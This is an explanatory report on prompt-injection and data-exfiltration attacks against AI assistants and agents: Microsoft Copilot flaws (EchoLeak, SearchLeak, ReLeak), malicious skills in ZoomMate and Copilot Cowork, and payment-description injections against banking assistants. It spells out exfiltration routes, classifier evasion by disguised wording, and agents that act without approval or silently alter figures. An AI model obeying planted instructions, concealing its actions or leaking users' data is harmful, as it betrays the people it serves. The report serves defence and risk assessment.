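Microsoft had foreseen that too. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server, which the policy didn't prevent. Aim had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

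Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the victim, so the email also included an instruction not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral think the victim would have seen what looked like a broken image.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched to answer the employee's question. This was much less than the whole mailbox, but the attacker didn't need to know what information the company had, because Copilot had already retrieved the material relevant to the question.

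### The score, the fix and the victims

Severity scores for software flaws run from 0 to 10. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical) in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists it at 7.5 (high) in its own *CVE-2025-32711*.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that the five months the fix took were on the "(very) high side". Microsoft made the final change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked link notation from external content, but they had no access to its internals and didn't reproduce the attack.

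Microsoft told Goldman that no Microsoft customers were affected, and Aim knew of no victims. Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, so its statement is some evidence, though it didn't explain how it had checked. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because the browser's request went to a genuine Microsoft domain. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

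Aim presented EchoLeak as a breakthrough, but Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* calls it an extended variant of known attacks. Microsoft had already fixed a leak through images in Bing Chat in 2023, and later one in a tool for developers, as Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* recounts.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

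The security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak. The victim had to click a link, but the link led to a real Microsoft website. Tools that look for suspicious addresses were therefore unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

Many search pages put the search words in the web address so that people can save or share a search. Copilot Enterprise Search did too, but it treated the words as a request to the assistant and ran them as soon as the page opened. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that a single click on a link could therefore make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

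Microsoft converted any web code in Copilot's answer to harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displays an answer while Copilot is still writing it, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy also failed, much as it had in EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches any picture a user points it to, so Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server.

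SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the place reserved for the user's request, so the software recorded them as the victim's words. Labeling every email as untrusted would therefore not have helped. The attacker also chose what Copilot searched for and didn't have to wait for the victim to ask a useful question.

In its demonstration, Varonis stole only the title of an email, but titles sometimes contain one-time security codes, which an attacker could use to get into another account. Varonis says an attacker could also steal the text of emails, calendar entries, meeting notes, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, as long as the victim could open them and Copilot had indexed them.

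Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5. The Hacker News reports a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft recorded no exploitation and said that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers needn't do anything. It didn't explain what it had changed, and Varonis reports only that Microsoft patched the chain. Breaking any one of the chain's three steps would have stopped SearchLeak as demonstrated. If Microsoft closed only the route through Bing, for example, a URL could still be used to give Copilot instructions, but an attacker would need another way to get the data out. Varonis recommends cleaning answers as they are displayed and treating any allowed domain that fetches outside addresses as a possible route for leaking data.

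### A false message inside a trusted summary

An attacker may gain more by adding content to a summary than by stealing data. Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso, added instructions to the end of emails and asked Copilot to summarise them in three places. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes how the results differed.

| Where the user asked for a summary | What Copilot did |
|---|---|
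| Summarize button in Outlook | Refused when the planted text was obvious. With longer, more realistic emails, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let parts of the planted text through |
| Copilot pane beside the email in Outlook | Ignored the planted text or refused in most cases, but obeyed it in some instances, depending on the email program |
| Copilot in Teams | Was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's addition |

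Permiso gave no counts, so its ranking is an impression from hands-on testing rather than a comparison of measured success rates. Permiso expects users to settle on whichever version of Copilot gives them an answer, because they think of it as one product. An adviser who gets a refusal in Outlook may then try Teams, where Permiso found the attack most likely to work.

The planted text made the assistant write an ordinary business summary, followed by a security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device and a link for securing the account. Ahmeti told eSecurity Planet (*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*) that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the alert became when it appeared in the assistant's own window. The sender can hide the planted text from human readers, as Bargury did in his document.

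This attack can do harm even if no data leaves the firm, but Permiso found that some data could leave. In one test, Copilot searched for the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague and put material from them into the attacker's link. Clicking the link would have sent that material out. Permiso stresses that theft isn't guaranteed, because the outcome depends on the user's permissions and the firm's other controls.

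Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of Permiso's report in January 2026, finished its fix on 11 March and catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-26133. Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* gives a severity score of 7.1. Permiso says Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some programs displayed content and handled links. Fixing those would make a fake alert less dangerous, but a false statement in plain text could still mislead a reader without a link.

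### A wealth manager's mailbox

Suppose the same adviser also looks after Peter Hale, who is selling his engineering company. The adviser's mailbox and folders hold Hale's emails, his bank and investment statements, a draft sale agreement from his lawyers, and Mrs Dunn's file. Copilot can search all of it, which is why the adviser finds it useful.

On Thursday morning the adviser asks what is outstanding on the Hale sale. Copilot fetches the draft agreement, two statements and some recent emails. It also fetches an email from an attacker who knows nothing about Hale but has written about sale paperwork in general terms. A flaw like EchoLeak could let the attacker obtain the price and the account numbers while the adviser reads a sensible answer. If the buyer is a listed company, the price might be worth more to the attacker than the account numbers, because other investors don't know it yet.

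Correct permissions would limit the damage. An adviser who can open only their own clients' files exposes fewer people than one who covers for the whole office, so removing unused access helps. But the stranger's email could still steer Copilot, because the adviser needs access to the Hale file and the mailbox.

A firm could instead keep its most sensitive files away from the assistant. Microsoft (2025) says administrators can use sensitivity labels to control which data Copilot uses, and can stop it from summarising labelled files. This control doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But someone has to label the files correctly, and Hale may have discussed the same price in an unlabelled email. The adviser would also lose Copilot's help with the sale agreement, perhaps the longest document in the folder.

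Reddy and Gujral suggest that the assistant answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user asks for it. This might suit an engineer looking up company policy. At a wealth manager, clients are outsiders, and most questions about a client concern something the client sent. The firm could make an exception for known clients, but then an attacker who broke into Hale's email account would be trusted too.

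Screening can help a little. Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 can now check incoming email for injected instructions before it reaches the mailbox, but according to Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*, this doesn't make files, Teams messages or web pages safe. A statement that Hale uploads to a shared folder would bypass this check.

None of these controls deals well with a false message. Shortly before the sale completes, an email might get Copilot to add to its summary that Hale's lawyers have changed the account for the proceeds. The adviser would read this in Copilot's wording, among details that are all correct. Blocking every route by which data could leave wouldn't help, because the attacker can divert Hale's money without extracting any data. The adviser would have to open the original email or, better, phone the lawyers, the same check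 that would protect Mrs Dunn.

### What a patch settles

Microsoft says it has fixed all of the reported flaws, and there is no good reason to doubt it. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so a fix can reach every customer without anyone installing it. Researchers reported the flaws privately, and there are no known victims. Some of the fixes are what Microsoft calls deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail however the model behaves. For example, if the browser can't load images from a given address, no wording in an email can make it load one.

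In July 2025, Microsoft made the broader claim that when someone reports a flaw, it protects against "the general class of issues, including variants", and gave leaks through images as an example. Later findings are hard to reconcile with that claim. In 2026, SearchLeak used an image and an allowed Microsoft domain, as EchoLeak had the year before. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, another chain of flaws that Varonis had found in Copilot and Microsoft had patched.

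In December, the team behind EchoLeak, which now works for Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how one sent data out through an image address that Bing fetched. Another had Copilot create a document containing an address, which one of Microsoft's background services then visited. The third used Copilot's tool for running code, despite the barriers meant to keep that tool off the internet. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot refused a blunt instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. Aim had used much the same disguise to get past the classifier almost two years earlier.

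Most of the researchers who found these flaws work for companies that sell protection against them, and Copilot attracts attention because so many businesses use it, so the list can't show that Copilot is less safe than its rivals. It does suggest that Microsoft has been blocking routes for leaking data one at a time, while the model still follows instructions in text from outsiders. Cato's researchers also used AI agents to generate and test their malicious prompts, which may make the next route quicker to find.

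Microsoft's engineers call indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of current models, and the company advises developers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. A firm that buys Copilot should probably assume the same.

A patch also doesn't protect data before its release. Researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Each flaw therefore stayed open for between 28 and 109 days after Microsoft learned of it, on top of however long it had existed before. An adviser using Copilot in those weeks had no way of knowing about the flaws, and only the data that the firm had already kept out of Copilot's reach was protected.

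## Meeting and office agents that can act: ZoomMate and Copilot Cowork

In the attacks on Copilot, researchers had to work hard to get the data out because Microsoft had tried to block every route. An agent can make stealing data much easier, since it may be designed to contact websites and send messages. It can also do damage without leaking anything, for example by changing a client's record or emailing a client in the adviser's name.

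In 2026 the security company PromptArmor published attacks on two office agents, Zoom's ZoomMate and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. PromptArmor sells assessments of the AI features in other companies' products, including one on Zoom (PromptArmor's *How do you protect your data when using AI in Zoom*), so it benefits when buyers worry about those features. Its reports describe demonstrations and mention no real victims.

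### A weekly report from ZoomMate

Zoom (2026) launched ZoomMate on 1 June as a product that turns workplace conversations into completed work. It can carry out tasks in Salesforce, which many firms use as their client record system. According to PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI*, it can also draw on data from across the user's Zoom account and from connected services such as OneDrive. For some tasks, the agent runs programs in an environment on Zoom's servers. Those programs could apparently contact any website, and neither users nor administrators had a setting to prevent it.

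In the demonstration, the user uploaded a skill for writing meeting reports and later asked ZoomMate for a report on the week's meetings. A skill is a reusable file of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that an agent loads when a task needs it. This skill included a malicious program, which ZoomMate ran while preparing the report. The program contacted the attacker's server every few seconds for commands, ran them and sent back the results. The attacker could take meeting transcripts, messages and data from connected services.

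ZoomMate's attacker could see what was available before deciding what to take, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to write every instruction in advance and could take only what Copilot had retrieved.

The user received a normal-looking report. Clicking "stop" or closing Zoom didn't end the attack, because the program was running on Zoom's servers. An adviser who became suspicious and clicked "stop" would probably think they had ended the attack.

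PromptArmor says an attacker could do the same without a skill, by hiding an instruction in an email that ZoomMate reads. It demonstrated only the version with the skill, and didn't report how many times it tried the attack. The email version is presumably harder, since the attacker would have to get the model to run a program the user never chose.

PromptArmor concluded that the internet access "appears to be an intended functionality", so it had no specific vulnerability to report to Zoom and published the attack to inform users of the risk. Zoom doesn't appear to have responded publicly. When a user uploads a skill, Zoom warns that it hasn't verified the skill and that the user should make sure they trust its creator. PromptArmor reasonably considers this warning inadequate because it doesn't mention that a skill can run programs or send data elsewhere.

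Microsoft treated a very similar attack as a vulnerability. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a user who asked Cowork to check two documents for inconsistencies, using a skill found online. The skill produced the full report but also gave an attacker remote control, which the stop button again did not end. Microsoft runs Cowork's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment designed to block untrusted websites, so the attacker had to bypass a protection that Zoom apparently never had. PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed eight weeks later that it had mitigated it.

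ZoomMate's customers can't expect a patch for behavior that the vendor intended. A firm choosing an agent should therefore ask which websites the agent's programs can reach, as well as whether the vendor has fixed known flaws.

### Copilot Cowork and the message to oneself

Copilot Cowork works across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive with the user's own permissions, mostly using Anthropic's Claude models. It was still in preview in May 2026, when PromptArmor published its first attack on it, and has since become generally available.

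Microsoft says Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

Microsoft hasn't explained the exception, but it probably reasoned that approval mainly stops information from reaching the wrong person, and a message to oneself appears to reach nobody new. Approving one's own reminders would also be tiresome. However, the message could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened it, Teams or Outlook fetched those images, which leaked data through the image addresses, as in EchoLeak. Microsoft's limits on loading images don't solve this because, as TechRadar points out, they apply only to the browser.

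In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user asked Cowork to review what they had worked on that week, which triggered a skill the user had uploaded. Five of the skill's 81 lines were malicious and described a service that would supposedly create document previews for the recap. To use it, Cowork collected links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. It put the links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened Teams, the attacker received the links and could download the files. The user could expand a list of Cowork's steps, but it never showed the contents of the message.

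The attack worked in all five trials, but that is a small sample. An attack that succeeds only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. When PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7 instead of letting Cowork choose between it and a less advanced model, Cowork searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them.

*Cowork can't send emails?*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, gives some outside support for PromptArmor's account of the exception. The user wrote that a test message to their own address had gone through, but messages to other people needed an approval dialog that never appeared. However, much of the explanation in the post came from Cowork, which could be wrong about how its own software works.

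Microsoft states that Cowork "doesn't execute sensitive actions without your explicit consent". This is consistent with PromptArmor's finding only if sending oneself a message doesn't count as a sensitive action. Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the report or said whether the exception still exists, but it evidently read the research. PromptArmor's *Skill Accesses Deepseek Despite Copilot Cowork Admin Opt-out* found that Cowork's built-in skill checker looks for hidden images that leak data, and that a comment in its code mentions PromptArmor.

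A firm can also block downloads from its most sensitive SharePoint sites, which removes the links this attack relied on. But this would considerably restrict staff, who could view those files only in a browser and couldn't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Commenting on the attack, Willison (2026) said the biggest continuing challenge in designing agents is stopping them from leaking data to attackers.

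### Skills as a supply-chain risk

The assistant was only supposed to read Colin's household budget and the stranger's email about sale paperwork. A model that obeys instructions in either has made a mistake, and a filter has some chance of catching an instruction where it doesn't belong. But a skill consists of instructions that the agent has good reason to follow, so nothing distinguishes five malicious lines from the 76 useful ones they are mixed with.

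If the skill includes a program, the attacker may not need to fool the model, because the agent runs the program when the user chooses the skill. This is closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection, so a programmer who reviews the code is more likely to catch it than to spot a persuasive injected instruction.

Security specialists call this a supply-chain risk because the firm depends on whoever wrote or last changed something it uses. PromptArmor reports that people often get skills from online marketplaces, where attackers have uploaded malicious ones. Microsoft validates the plugins in its app store, but not the skills that users write or upload. Cowork finds these skills in a folder in the user's OneDrive at the start of every conversation. A malicious skill therefore remains available until someone removes it, while a malicious email has an effect only if the assistant retrieves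 it.

Colleagues can also share skills, and Microsoft says the owner's later edits reach everyone automatically. This makes it easy to correct a template, but it also means a skill may change after the firm has approved it. An attacker who took over one adviser's account could reach the whole office by editing a popular skill for writing file notes.

*When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) recounts a conference talk by the security company Altered Security about an attack that changes a skill the victim already trusts. A fictional finance chief used the skill to summarise newsletters from her private Gmail account. The attacker first tricked her into granting access to her Microsoft account, then replaced the skill's file in her OneDrive. The new version still summarised the newsletters, but also collected personal details from her email and saved them to her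 OneDrive, where the attacker could read them.

The attacker had already broken into the account and used the changed skill to get into her Gmail, which the stolen access did not cover. Cowork's safeguards weren't triggered, because Cowork had only saved a file to her own storage. The speaker said the attack had taken a lot of trial and error and had worked for about two months.

Documents can act much like skills when people reuse them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a test by Håkon Måløy in which hidden text in a Word file made Copilot halve every financial figure in a first-quarter report. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the report. The same thing happened when Måløy used that report to draft the next quarter's without the original file, so the hidden text now came from a document the company had produced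 itself. Microsoft made two changes in response, but Måløy said similar attacks still worked when he published in July.

PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends that an administrator review every custom skill before anyone uses it. Heil would also give each skill an owner and track changes, as programmers do with code. Microsoft lets firms log when a user adds, removes or shares a skill. These logs may not catch someone who edits an existing file, as Altered Security's attacker did. A small advice firm could reasonably allow only a few skills, store them where advisers can't edit them, and have someone reread them after each change.

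### What the adviser is asked to approve

Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, a public description of the product and its limits, calls user approval the product's "primary safety mechanism". Before a sensitive action, Cowork shows a dialog with a preview of the content, such as a draft email, or sometimes only a summary of the plan. The dialog labels medium- and high-risk actions. The user can approve the action once, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation. When several requests are waiting, "Approve All" accepts them together.

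The dialog can stop crude attacks. An adviser who sees a draft email sending Hale's bank statements to a stranger will probably cancel it. But an agent does much of its work without showing the dialog.

| What Cowork does | What the user sees or approves |
|---|---|
| Searches files and emails | Progress updates such as "Searching OneDrive" |
| Runs a program | Possibly no individual steps |
| Messages the user's own account | No approval in PromptArmor's test, and no view of the content in the list of steps |
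| Emails someone else | A preview to approve, unless the user has chosen "Don't ask again" |
| Runs a scheduled task | Possibly only approvals given in advance |

The last row comes from Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, which says Copilot may collect approvals during setup so that a task can later run unattended. A weekly review of the adviser's work is an obvious task to schedule, but nobody is watching if a bad skill runs during it. Microsoft's documents also differ on how much people can see. The application card says each action is visible in the conversation, but Microsoft tells users elsewhere that some background operations, such as running scripts, don't show individual steps. The remote-control attack on Cowork took place in such a script.

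There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read an agent's requests. The closest comes from the security company Trail of Bits, whose *Mitigating ELUSIVE COMET Zoom remote control attacks* (2025) describes real attackers who asked for control of people's computers during what appeared to be business calls. It suggests that victims might agree because they are used to approving Zoom's prompts and do so automatically, because the dialog doesn't make the danger clear, and because they are concentrating on the conversation. These explanations are plausible, but Trail of Bits didn't measure them.

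Advisers would have many chances to form the same habit. Someone with eight to ten client meetings a week, like the AMP advisers, might approve an email, a calendar entry and a record update after each, or 24 to 30 requests a week. If one request in a thousand were malicious, an adviser would typically approve requests for more than 30 weeks before seeing a malicious one. By then, they would have come to see reading the requests as a waste of time.

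PromptArmor advises firms to prohibit "Don't ask again" for actions such as sending emails and changing files. This closes a gap but produces more approval requests, so advisers may pay less attention to each. Asking less often about routine matters, and showing more detail when a request concerns money, contact details or a client's risk level, would probably help more. Microsoft (2026) is developing something similar for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. The firm would choose which tools always need a person's approval, and the software would enforce this whatever the agent's instructions. A user could still approve a tool for the whole session.

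Careful reading doesn't always help either. In Måløy's test, Copilot halved all the figures without mentioning it. A report with every number halved can still look sensible, so someone checking the draft would have needed to compare it with the source documents.

### The agent after Mrs Dunn's review

Suppose Mrs Dunn's adviser now uses an agent that drafts follow-up emails and updates client records. This is plausible because ZoomMate can work in Salesforce, and Cowork has a plugin for Microsoft's sales and client record software. After the call with Colin, three approval requests appear: an email to Mrs Dunn, a change of address and a change of risk level to "high". Each preview accurately describes what the agent will do. The adviser has another client waiting and clicks "Approve All".

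The dialog would have been more useful if it had shown the old risk level beside the new one and named Colin as the source of the change. The firm could also remove the agent's permission to change these two fields and have advisers update them by hand, which would take perhaps a minute per client.

On Friday the same adviser asks for a summary of the week's meetings, using a skill that a colleague recommended. If the skill is malicious, the adviser would still get the summary, but the attacker might get Mrs Dunn's transcript and the price of Hale's company. A better approval dialog wouldn't help, because in PromptArmor's attacks the user never had a harmful action to approve. To prevent the theft, the firm would need to check the skill beforehand or use an agent that couldn't contact the attacker's server.

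Microsoft leaves much of this responsibility with its customers. In the application card, it tells firms to make sure users know they are responsible for reviewing and approving what Cowork does, and says Cowork isn't intended for financial transactions that bypass approval processes. For the personal-account preview of Cowork, Microsoft warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and that users are responsible for its actions. Mrs Dunn's adviser could therefore be responsible for a message that Cowork sent without asking and without showing its contents in the list of steps.

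## A small bank transfer that turns a bank's assistant against its customer

Some banks' apps now include an assistant that customers can ask about their accounts in ordinary language. These assistants have the same weakness as an adviser's assistant, because other people wrote some of the text in the customer's account. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, has described how a transfer of a cent or two made one European bank's assistant deceive the customer.

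### From a payment description to a false login request

A bank transfer can include a short description written by the payer, such as an invoice number or "rent for May", which appears in the recipient's list of transactions. In Blue41's test, the attacker's only action was to send a tiny transfer with instructions in this field. They needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

The customer later opened the bank's app and asked the assistant to show their recent transactions. The software fetched the records, including the attacker's transfer, and put them in the model's context. The model then followed the instructions in the transfer's description and showed the customer a request to prove their identity again, as if the bank required it. Blue41 calls this spearphishing, or phishing tailored to a particular person. Blue41 doesn't say where the request led, though its advice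 to restrict links suggests the message contained a link.

People who distrust emails claiming to come from their bank will often open the bank's app to check, but here the false message was in the app. It could also mention real transactions, because the model had them in its context, whereas an ordinary fraudster would have to guess. Banking apps also often ask people to log in again.

The attacker needs the customer's account number, but people give that to anyone who owes them money, and businesses print it on their invoices. Blue41's post gives the amount as both €0.01 and €0.02, but the attack works the same way with either. At €0.02 each, transfers to 10,000 customers would cost €200, although a bank might well notice so many tiny payments from one account.

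### How well supported the case is

Blue41 ran a controlled test and reports no real victims. It doesn't say how many times it tried the attack or which model the assistant used. Its post ends by inviting financial firms to book a call, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger.

The post doesn't name the bank, but a thread on the forum Hacker News, *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (tvissers, 2026), linked to the post at a web address that included the name of bunq, a Dutch bank. The name also appears on Blue41's home page. Neither mention is confirmation from bunq, and no outside researcher appears to have reproduced the test.

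The closest independent support comes from Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), in which the security firm examined the chatbot of its own business bank, also unnamed. The bank's web page had an old kind of flaw called cross-site scripting, so it ran code that appeared in the chatbot's replies instead of displaying it as text. Positive Security first triggered the flaw by typing into the chat, which threatened nobody else. It then looked for ways an outsider could supply the text.

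One way to deliver the attack was a PDF invoice with hidden white text. The code ran when the user uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee. The other way was the payment reference, the description attached to a transfer in SEPA, the European system for euro transfers. SEPA limits a reference to 140 characters and forbids some of the symbols that web code needs, so such an attack would be very unlikely to work through an ordinary banking website. But Positive Security split the text across two one-cent transfers, and the model joined the pieces and restored the missing symbols.

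Code running this way could do almost anything the customer could. Positive Security's demonstration only fetched the user's email address, but the firm says the bank's extra login checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

In the video of the transfer version, the user's request repeated some of the instructions because the researchers were wary of sending many such payments through a live bank. The video therefore shows a bank's assistant reading and using text from payment references, but doesn't show that the references alone could take it over when a customer asks an ordinary question. Blue41 says it has done that, but the only evidence is its own account.

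Positive Security's bank fixed the flaw on 15 July 2026, two days after the report, apparently by making the page treat every reply as plain text. This stops the code from running but wouldn't stop a false message like the one in Blue41's test, which needs only ordinary sentences.

### Why the filters missed the text

The bank in Blue41's test already had filters. Blue41 says a crude injection is easy to catch, but a carefully written one can look much like ordinary transaction data when viewed in isolation.

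Honest payment descriptions often contain requests. Someone paying back a friend might write "please check this arrived", and a tenant might ask the landlord to call about the deposit. A filter that reads only the description has to distinguish attacks from requests like these, and such requests are usually harmless. The danger arises when the words reach a model that speaks for the bank, has the customer's transactions in its context and can write a message in the app. "Please check your details" is harmless from a friend, but it becomes fraud if the bank's assistant repeats it as the bank's own request and adds a link.

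An attacker can also split an attack across several pieces of text. Positive Security's two transfers each held half of what the attack needed, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have missed the full attack. An explicit command to the bank's AI in the researchers' invoice tended to set off the safeguards, but a polite request to verify an unusual name did not. Aim's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

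Attacks are also rare compared with honest payments. Suppose a bank receives a million transfers a day, ten of which carry an injection, and its filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one honest description in a thousand. The filter would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day for nine real attacks, too many for staff to sensibly review. The bank could instead keep the flagged descriptions from the model and still list the payments in the app as usual. A false alarm would then barely affect the customer, so a bank can use a much stricter filter here than an adviser can on incoming email.

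### What the bank could change

Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies and then checked together that the bank's changes had solved the problem. Blue41 doesn't say which remedies the bank chose.

The simplest defence is to give the model fewer fields. A question about how much someone spent last month needs dates, amounts and payees, so the software can leave out the descriptions. Payees also need care, since a business chooses its own trading name. For lists of transactions, commenters in the thread that tvissers started suggested having the model write a placeholder for each description, which the app replaces with the real text after the model has finished. The customer then sees every description without the model reading any of them. An attacker could still write a false message in the description, but it would appear beside the payer's name as the payer's words.

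This doesn't work when the answer depends on what the descriptions mean. If a customer asks which payments were for the school trip, something has to interpret the descriptions. Ordinary search software could find the word "trip" but would miss "coach and museum".

The app could have made the false login request less dangerous by removing every link that didn't lead to one of the bank's own pages. But as the attacks on Copilot showed, an approved address can still pass data on to other sites. A false message can also give a phone number instead of a link, or ask the customer to type a security code into the chat. Blue41 therefore recommends controls on requests for login details as well. A bank could also make genuine identity checks appear only in a part of the app that the model can't write to, and tell customers that the assistant will never ask them to log in.

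Blue41 also recommends separating data from instructions. One commenter plans to ask about every new AI product, "how do you plan on separating data from instructions?" This is a good question for a vendor, but the answer needs to be specific. If the vendor only labels the descriptions as data, the model may still follow instructions in them, as Zverev and colleagues' tests showed. Placeholders separate the two more firmly because the text never reaches the model that answers the customer.

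Finally, the bank could monitor the assistant, which is what Blue41 sells. Its software builds a profile of the data an assistant normally uses, the tools it calls and the replies it gives, then looks for departures from that profile. For example, a reply containing an outside web address is worth investigating if the assistant has never included one before. Monitoring could alert the bank to a new attack and help it find the affected customers. But unless the software holds back a suspicious reply, the customer will already have read it. The software might also miss a false sentence written in the assistant's usual style. Blue41's post gives no figures for how many attacks its monitoring catches or how many false alarms it raises.

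Removing text the model doesn't need seems the best place to start, because it works no matter how cleverly the attacker writes. This applies the principle of least privilege to individual fields. Monitoring makes the most sense for questions that require the model to read what a stranger wrote.

### The same fields in an adviser's systems

An adviser's assistant reads similar fields. The designers of the forms and databases probably thought of them as places to store information, and had no reason to ask whether text written by a stranger could change how software behaved.

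| Field | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who pays money into the client's account |
| Client form | The client, or a relative or AI agent filling it in for them. On a public enquiry form, anyone |
| Uploaded statement | The bank that issued it, everyone who paid into the account, and anyone who could edit the file before the upload |
| Client note | The firm's staff and, indirectly, anyone whose words a colleague or note-taker copied into it |

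The statement is the most awkward of these because it contains payment references written by other people. Suppose an attacker finds the account number of Peter Hale's engineering company on an invoice and sends it one cent, with a sentence in the payment reference. Hale doesn't notice a payment that small. At the end of the quarter he uploads the company's bank statement for his adviser, whose assistant reads it to summarise the company's finances. The attacker's sentence is now in the assistant's context, although the attacker has never contacted the adviser and may not know that Hale has one.

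A provenance label on the whole file would be misleading in this case. It would correctly show that Hale uploaded a document from his bank, and a firm might reasonably trust both Hale and the bank, but a stranger wrote one line of the document. Each field would need its own label, so that the software treats the figures as the bank's and the references as the payers'. If the assistant's summary then goes into the client notes, even these labels may be lost, as Colin's name was from the note about his aunt.

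Nobody seems to have published a test of this route, and it could easily fail. The statement might cut the reference short, or the assistant might take only figures from the statement. A firm can build on the second possibility as a defence by having ordinary software extract the date, amount and payer from each line, and letting the model see the reference only when an adviser's question calls for it.

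### American banks and their customers' own agents

In October 2026, a different problem with AI and bank accounts made the news in the United States. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that major banks were finding unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents had tried to do things that appeared "independent of user instructions". Unlike the bank's own assistant in Blue41's attack, these agents belonged to outside companies, and customers had generally let them in by sharing their login details.

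"Unauthorised" in the report therefore mostly means that the customer had approved the agent but the bank hadn't. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and the report is reasonable evidence that customers are sharing logins with agents, that several banks are restricting them, and that many banks can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions. Mills doesn't say how many agents had exceeded their instructions. Sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while the bank's spokesperson said it hadn't observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

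Mills later told CBS News that the agents weren't draining accounts and were largely doing what their users had asked. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives one example of an agent acting without first consulting the account holder, when it called a bank with a complaint. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that the reports don't establish any financial losses.

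None of this coverage attributes the agents' behaviour to prompt injection. The agent that complained may have taken a vague request too far, with no attacker involved. But prompt injection can't be ruled out, because a bank that can't recognise an agent following its customer's instructions would also struggle to recognise that an agent had been manipulated.

The banks responded in different ways. The positions below come from Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Durva More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, which drew on reporting by Yahoo Finance and Snopes.

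| Bank | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Since 27 October, has barred outside services from using customers' login details |
| Citi | Doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but allows some read-only sharing |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | Since 24 November, has treated transactions by an agent the customer authorised as the customer's own |
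| PNC | From December, bars outside agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them |

Several banks also warned customers that they could bear the losses. Citi changed its user agreement in November to make customers responsible for what an outside agent does with the access they give it. In *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, TechRadar interprets this to cover hacked agents, and adds that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. So a customer might have to bear the loss if an attacker's payment description tricked an outside agent into sending money, but would not automatically bear it if the same trick worked on the bank's own assistant.

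But a warning in a contract doesn't settle who pays. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that federal consumer protection law may still cover some unauthorised electronic transfers. A court or regulator might have to decide whether a customer who authorised an agent also authorised a payment that a stranger tricked the agent into making.

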